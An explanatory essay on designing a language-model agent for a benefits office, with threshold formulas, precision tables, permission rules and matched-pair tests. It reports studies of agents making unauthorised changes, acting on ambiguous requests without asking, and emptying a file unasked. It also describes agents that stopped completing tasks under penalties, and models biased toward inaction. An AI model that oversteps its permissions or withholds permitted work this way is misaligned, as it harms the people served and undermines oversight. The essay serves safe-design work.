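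*RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with penalties, recommends penalising harmful actions but never failures to act. Its agents stopped completing tasks altogether when trained with a penalty and no reward for the task. The rule is sensible for training, but it would let an agent that handles benefits avoid penalties by letting applications expire.

Other recent work tests agents built on large language models, which can edit files, send emails and change records. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks and recorded every change the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs, from 5.5% for the best model to 25.9% for the worst. When a request was ambiguous, for example because two emails fitted the description, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, despite instructions to ask.

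*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 150 coding tasks. In one task, the agent had to add one file's contents to another without duplicating them if the script ran again. One agent did this by emptying the original file, which nobody had asked it to do. On average, the models completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. These figures don't show how often agents do damage in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm.

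The two tests differ in much the same way as the two penalties. Chen and colleagues count only harm. The office test counts any unauthorised change, so starting a payment without permission would count as much as stopping one.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a widely used standard that lets developers mark an agent's tools as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. It also describes a separate guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A developer could label a tool that stops payments as destructive but not one that starts them.

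Testing an agent once is not enough, because harmful behavior may appear in only some runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that every family of models it measured sometimes did damage, but none did so on every attempt at any task. If an agent wrongly stops a payment in one run out of ten, a single test will miss the fault 90% of the time, and an office would need 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it. None of these tests involved benefits. To find out whether an agent treats recipients and applicants differently, an office could give it the same file many times, describing the person as a recipient in half the runs and as an applicant in the rest.

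## A benefits agent worked through: thresholds, order of steps and permissions

In this hypothetical example, the office handling the warehouse worker's food assistance uses an agent built on a large language model. The agent reads payslips, letters and database records, estimates how likely someone is to be ineligible, and either acts or asks an official to act. The office wants it to be more careful about withdrawing a payment than about refusing one. The figures used for this agent are illustrative.

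A side-effect penalty would not be enough, because it does not depend on who is entitled to the money. The office also has to decide how sure the agent must be, what it must do first and what it may never do by itself.

### How sure the agent must be

If the agent withdraws a payment from someone who still qualifies, the mistake costs H. This covers the missing money and whatever follows from it, such as late fees or an eviction. If the agent keeps paying someone who no longer qualifies, the mistake costs V. Let p be the probability that the recipient is ineligible. Withdrawing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and continuing has an expected cost of p × V. Withdrawing is the better choice only if:

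p × V > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > H / (H + V)

Suppose V is 100. If H is also 100, the agent should withdraw only when p is above 50%. If H is 200, the threshold is 67%, and if H is 400, it is 80%.

The same reasoning gives a threshold of R / (R + G) for refusing an applicant, where R is the harm from a wrongful refusal and G the harm from a wrongful grant. If R is 200 and G is 100, the agent needs to be 67% sure before it refuses. If losing the money hurts 1.3 times as much as not getting it, H is 260 and the threshold for a withdrawal is 72%. If it hurts twice as much, H is 400 and the threshold is 80%, so even this much loss aversion raises the threshold by only 13 percentage points.

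Any office that stops payments at some level of doubt is already acting on a ratio of H to V, even if nobody has written it down. Officials may still dislike putting a number on an eviction, and they will disagree about what the number should be.

### Why a flag means less for a recipient

Suppose the office has a check that catches 90% of ineligible people and wrongly flags 5% of eligible ones. It runs the check on 10,000 recipients and 10,000 applicants. Of the applicants, 20% are ineligible, but only 2% of the recipients are, because the office screened them when they applied.

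| | Recipients | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible people | 200 | 2,000 |
| Ineligible people flagged | 180 | 1,800 |
| Eligible people flagged | 490 | 400 |
| Precision | 27% | 82% |

The check is equally accurate for both groups, but a flagged applicant is probably ineligible and a flagged recipient probably isn't. With a 67% threshold for everyone, the agent could refuse the applicant on this evidence but could not withdraw the recipient's payment. Some asymmetry is therefore right even for an office that gives losses no extra weight. An office that stopped payments on this flag would be treating a wrongful withdrawal as only about 37% as bad as a wrongful continuation.

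The numbers depend on the check as well as on the group. In the pilot of HMRC's travel match, 61% of the people flagged were ineligible, although only about 1% of all claimants were. The match must therefore have flagged eligible people far less often than this check does.

### When the earlier decision gets old

Recipients have this advantage because the office has already found them eligible, but that finding goes out of date. Suppose 3% of eligible recipients stop qualifying each year without telling the office, and nobody rechecks their files.

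| Years since the last check | Share of recipients who are ineligible | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 27% |
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 3 | 11% | 68% |
| 5 | 16% | 77% |
| 7 | 21% | 83% |

After seven years, a flag is about as strong evidence against a recipient as against a new applicant. The agent should therefore record when someone last confirmed each fact and give older confirmations less weight. How quickly the weight falls depends on the fact. A casual worker's wages may change within weeks, while a damaged spine like Carl's may stay the same for decades.

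A recipient who has had the money for seven years probably relies on it more than one who has had it for a month. Her H may rise over time while the evidence in her favour weakens, so the office shouldn't combine the two in a single "existing recipient" bonus.

### A second source and a letter

The agent can improve its evidence before it acts by running a second check on the 670 flagged recipients. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and the two make their mistakes independently, it flags 162 of the 180 ineligible people and about 25 of the 490 eligible ones. Precision rises from 27% to 87%, which is above the 80% threshold.

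This works only if the second source is independent of the first. The warehouse worker's old job might appear in two databases because both copied it from the same employer's report. In that case the second database would repeat the mistake, and precision would stay at 27%.

The agent can also ask the recipient and keep paying while it waits. Let H be 400 and let V be 100 for a year of wrongful payments, so that one extra month costs about 8. Suppose that one in ten eligible people fails to answer the letter and loses the payment as a result, which costs 40 on average for each eligible person who gets a letter. The options then compare as follows:

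- Withdrawing now costs (1 − p) × 400.
- Asking first costs p × 8 + (1 − p) × 40.
- Continuing without asking costs p × 100.

Asking is the best option when p is between about 30% and 98%. An agent that can ask therefore needs to be about 98% sure before it stops a payment without asking, compared with 80% if it can't ask. Below 30%, sending a letter does more harm than good, because too many eligible people will lose money by not answering it.

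The office can change that by trying harder to reach people. If phone calls and a second letter reduce the one in ten to one in fifty, asking becomes worthwhile once a flag reaches about 8%. The agent could then look into a 27% flag, which it should have left alone before.

Failing to answer the letter is also evidence that a recipient is ineligible, but often not enough to justify ending the payment. Suppose 80% of ineligible recipients and 10% of eligible ones don't answer. Among flagged recipients who don't answer, 75% would be ineligible, which is below the 80% threshold. An agent that follows the formula would look for a second source before proposing to end the payment.

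Asking helps applicants less, because they have no payment to keep while the office waits. For them, the agent needs a short deadline and should fetch whatever records it can by itself.

### What the agent may do by itself

The office adds seven rules, each of which answers a failure in a real system.

| Rule | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| The agent may grant a benefit, but may only propose a refusal or a withdrawal | Australia's jobseeker system cancelled payments automatically after Parliament had given officials a choice |
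| Every proposal must state a legal rule and a fact about the period in question | Robodebt treated a yearly average as proof of what someone earned in a fortnight |
| An independent second source must support a withdrawal | Software in Telangana took a rickshaw puller for a car owner with a similar name |
| The office gives notice and keeps paying for a month | HMRC suspended payments before parents could reply |
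| A timely appeal restores the old payment automatically | Jacqueline Dearmore said Arkansas cut her care although she had appealed in time |
| The agent may propose at most 50 withdrawals a day | HMRC had stopped payments to more than 13,000 families before replies to its first large batch were due |
| Existing awards stay as they are when the model changes | Arkansas cut Bradley Ledgerwood's care by 43% although his condition was the same |

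The office enforces the first rule by giving the agent no tool that can stop a payment. An instruction in its prompt would be weaker, because a language model may misread or ignore it. If an official does not act on a proposal, the payment continues. It also continues if an award reaches its end date while a question about it is still open, so nobody loses a benefit only because the office was slow.

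The daily cap of 50 proposed withdrawals limits how many people a fault can affect before anyone notices. If the first replies arrive after 20 working days, the agent will have proposed at most 1,000 withdrawals by then, and those recipients will still have their money. At 20 minutes a file, the cap also limits the officials' workload to almost 17 hours a day, which is a full working day for at least two people.

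The freeze matters because a new model may read the same file differently. Before using one for existing awards, the office would compare its decisions with the old model's, as Arkansas could have done with its formula. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a legal version, a "material-model-change trigger", which would require an agency to go through a formal process before an update that in effect amends the rule its AI system applies. The freeze should also cover changes to the agent's written instructions. In Arkansas the office stopped admitting applicants. The freeze should not have that effect, so staff or the old model would have to handle new claims in the meantime.

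### Checking the reason the agent gives

A stated reason gives the recipient something to contradict, and software can test part of it. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used a language model to turn California's food assistance rules and the reasons officials gave in 50 appealed cases into logical statements. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then compared each reason with the rules.

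In one case, San Diego County had ended a single person's food assistance because of excess income. Wages of $728.11 and unemployment benefit of $1,950.30 came to $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082, so the solver accepted the reason. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver rejected the combination and identified the income rule as the source of the conflict.

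The solver was right in every test about income, residency, citizenship and savings, and in 90% of those about student status. It was less reliable at identifying the exact rule behind a conflict, especially in income cases. The faulty explanations were also easy to catch because the researchers had made them by reversing the outcome, whereas real errors are often subtler.

The solver doesn't check the facts it is given. If a notice said that the warehouse worker's wages put her over the limit, the solver would accept it, because someone with those wages would be ineligible. It can't detect that she left the job in the autumn. So the agent needs a second source for its facts even when its legal reasoning is sound.

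### What developers tell their agents to do

AI companies have published similar rules for agents in general. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an agent that finds a company is overspending on software. The company would probably want a person to approve before the agent cancels any subscriptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read files without permission but by default must ask before it changes anything. Users can give it lasting permission for routine tasks they trust it with, much as the office lets its agent make grants.

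The Model Spec (OpenAI, October 2025), which sets out rules for OpenAI's models, says that an assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, ask questions where appropriate, and limit side effects so that its mistakes do less damage. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents may fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, lists safety first and defines it as not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI.

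These rules support the design, but they are weak protection by themselves because they leave the model to judge which actions are sensitive. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* often acted on ambiguous requests despite instructions to ask first. A benefits office knows in advance that stopping a payment is sensitive, so it can take that judgment away from the model.

### How language models lean towards doing nothing

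Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. An agent with this bias might refuse doubtful applicants and keep paying doubtful recipients, because both choices leave things as they are. This could look like a stricter standard for withdrawals, but the agent's decisions would not depend on the evidence.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for this bias by comparing their answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did and, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes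 Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call.

The bias seems to come from training models to be chatbots. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both tendencies strongly, but the version without chatbot training and the one trained on data from psychology experiments did not.

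In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if the driver tells them to. In the second, the friend is about to kill it unless the driver objects. A driver who thinks the deer should die ought to speak up in the first version and stay silent in the second. If the driver does nothing both times, the default determines whether the deer dies.

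The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6% to 55%. It was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. An office should expect lower rates on ordinary files, because Lee and colleagues picked dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. The eight models in their main test averaged 30% on the chosen dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample from the full set.

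Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest rates of omission bias, 6%, but it chose to act in both versions 23% of the time. An agent like that might start the applicant's payment and stop the recipient's on identical evidence. Models from the same company can also differ greatly. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, OpenAI's GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in the classic trolley problem in 41.5% of 1,000 attempts, while its reasoning model o1-mini did so in 99.2%.

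Better prompts help only partly. When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to reason step by step, omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, but the opposite bias towards action rose from 6% to 14%. Telling the models to imagine the same case with the default reversed raised omission bias to 57%. The office therefore has to run both versions itself and compare the results, rather than tell its agent to imagine that the recipient was an applicant.

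### When the current state and inaction pull apart

*CogBias (2026)* distinguishes omission bias, a preference for inaction, from status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs. The two usually favour the same choice, but they can conflict at a renewal. If the warehouse worker's award expires on 30 June unless someone renews it, status quo bias favours renewing it, while omission bias favours letting it lapse.

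The wording of the question also matters. A model that tends to answer "no" may let her award end if the office asks "Should this award be renewed?" and keep it going if the office asks "Should this award be ended?" The agent should instead report a probability and the evidence behind it, and ordinary software should apply the threshold.

Keeping the threshold outside the model also keeps the prompt from changing it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered GPT-4o a series of coin tosses that could win it $6 or lose it a smaller or larger amount. Its choices gave a loss-aversion coefficient (lambda) of 1.09, meaning it weighed losses only slightly more than gains. After it read a summary of the study by Brown and colleagues that found a human average of 1.955, its lambda rose to 1.79, even though the summary described loss aversion as a bias. Qwen 2.5 shifted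 much less, to 1.17. An office that added background reading on loss aversion to its agent's instructions might unintentionally change how the agent weighs evidence.

An agent may also be biased toward its own past decisions. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change (2025)* found that a language model tended to keep an answer when it could see that it had given that answer earlier. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. If the same agent makes and reviews awards, the review should show which facts someone confirmed and when, but not that the agent made the original decision.

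All of these models are older than the strongest ones now available, and none of the experiments involved benefits. The experiments give the office reasons to test its own agent, but they don't show which way that agent will be biased.

### How models do on welfare files

There is less evidence from welfare cases. *Street-Level AI (2025)* compared language models' rankings of households in need of housing help with two official scoring systems and with caseworkers' decisions. The models' rankings had "virtually no correlation" with the official scores and were poor predictors of whom caseworkers helped. This doesn't prove the models were wrong, because the official scores also predicted those decisions poorly, and nobody knew which households needed help most.

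*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services (2026)* tested models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help caseworkers follow a theme through a family's file, but they could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, and they did worse as cases became more complex.

Both results are reasons to keep the agent's job narrow. The agent can find a payslip, compare two dates and add up income, and an official can check each step quickly. It should not estimate H for a particular family by guessing who would suffer most. The office can set H for everyone in advance and let officials raise it when they learn, for example, that a family faces eviction.

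### What the caution costs

These rules will leave the office paying some people who don't qualify, and the cost can be estimated from the 10,000 recipients. If the office stopped payments immediately after a single flag, it would miss 20 ineligible people and wrongly stop payments to 490 eligible ones. If it required a second source, it would miss 38 and wrongly propose to stop about 25. At $300 a month, the 18 extra ineligible people cost $64,800 a year, and a month's notice for the 162 it does find costs another $48,600. The total is about $113,000, or roughly $240 for each of the 465 eligible families that keep their payment, which is less than one month's benefit. This excludes the cost of staff time.

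The agent could still be more cautious than the office intended, particularly if its model tends towards inaction. The office should require it to propose a withdrawal whenever its estimate is above the threshold and the evidence is complete. Staff should also check a random sample of the recipients it did not flag, because otherwise an agent that never proposed a withdrawal would appear to make no mistakes.

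Fraud is a more serious problem for this design, because an agent that can grant benefits by itself is an obvious target. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites an official estimate that about 11% of US unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, or $100 billion, went to fraud. The office therefore needs limits on grants too. The agent could verify identity before any automatic grant and refer claims to an official when several share a bank account.

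Suspected fraud can also justify a lower threshold for withdrawal, because the office may never recover the money. If V rises to 400 and H is also 400, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%. But suspecting fraud doesn't strengthen the evidence for it. Ho and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and was wrong 93% of the time. Stopping a payment on a 7% chance of being right would be justified only if wrongly continuing it did more than 13 times as much harm as wrongly stopping it.

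### Harder entry

Justice Black predicted that agencies would investigate applicants more harshly if they could not easily remove recipients. The threshold for refusing an applicant, R / (R + G), shows why. With R at 200 and G at 100, the agent must be 67% sure that an applicant is ineligible before refusing. If stricter rules on withdrawal mean that a mistaken grant lasts three times as long, G rises to 300 and the threshold falls to 40%. An office seeking only to minimise its expected costs would then turn down applicants who probably qualify.

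The office could accept this, or it could fix the refusal threshold at 67% and accept the extra wrongful grants as a result of protecting recipients. The second choice seems fairer, because otherwise protecting recipients harms applicants, who don't have the same protection. That is also a reason to stop the agent from refusing anyone by itself. According to Ho and colleagues, officials handled nearly half of US food assistance denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice, so applicants already need better reasons and better checks than they get.

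### Officials who approve everything

The design depends on officials reading the agent's proposals, but they may click "approve" without reading them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, discuss automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice even when there are signs it is wrong. They argue that reviewers need enough time, the relevant information and real power to overturn a decision. They also admit that research hasn't established which kinds of review work best for benefits, or what training reviewers need.

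The office could have officials read the evidence and record a view before they see the agent's proposal. This takes longer, which is another reason for the daily cap. The office could also mix in proposals it knows are wrong, using old cases that staff have already settled. If officials approve 40 out of 50 of these, their review catches too few errors to protect people, and the office should pause withdrawals until it improves. A low rejection rate alone can't show this, because it could mean either that the agent is accurate or that officials aren't checking.

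### A test with matched pairs

Ho and colleagues argue that an agency that uses AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. Under *Mathews*, courts must weigh the risk of error, which they can't do if nobody has measured it. The office can measure how the agent treats recipients and applicants by giving it pairs of files that differ only in whether the person already has the benefit.

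The warehouse worker is applying for $300 a month in one file and has received it for two years in the other. Her household, documents and outdated job entry are the same in both. Each file also includes the share of people in that position, with that evidence, whom staff have found ineligible. The office runs each file in a separate session so that the agent never sees both.

An agent with thresholds of 67% for refusals and 80% for withdrawals should produce quite different results from one that merely prefers to do nothing.

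| Share found ineligible | Agent that follows the thresholds | Agent that prefers inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Grants the application, continues the payment | Fails to grant the application, continues the payment |
| 75% | Proposes a refusal, continues the payment | Fails to grant the application, continues the payment |
| 90% | Proposes a refusal, proposes a withdrawal | Fails to grant the application, continues the payment |

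The agent should treat the pair differently only in the 75% files. If it also does so at 50% or 90%, something other than the office's rule is influencing it.

Chance will produce some differences, so the office needs many pairs. Suppose it runs 400 pairs at 90%, and the agent treats the two people differently in 40 of them. If the recipient gets the better result in 30 of the 40 and the applicant in 10, chance is an unlikely explanation, because without bias a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 450 such tests.

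The wording also has to vary. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. Half the runs should therefore ask whether to pay and half whether not to pay, with the documents in a different order each time. A third version of each file could describe someone whose award is about to expire, to show whether the agent treats her as a recipient or as an applicant.

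In a further round, the office can leave out the stated share and ask the agent to estimate the probability of ineligibility from the evidence alone. The estimates should then be somewhat lower for recipients than for applicants, because fewer recipients are ineligible to begin with. Staff can compare the estimates with their findings in similar closed cases. If 27% of recipients with a certain kind of discrepancy turned out to be ineligible and the agent estimates 5%, it is giving the earlier award too much weight.

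Whenever the model or its instructions change, the office should repeat the test before it lifts the freeze on existing awards. It should also give its officials the same pairs, with the agent's proposals attached, because the officials make the final decision on every refusal and withdrawal.
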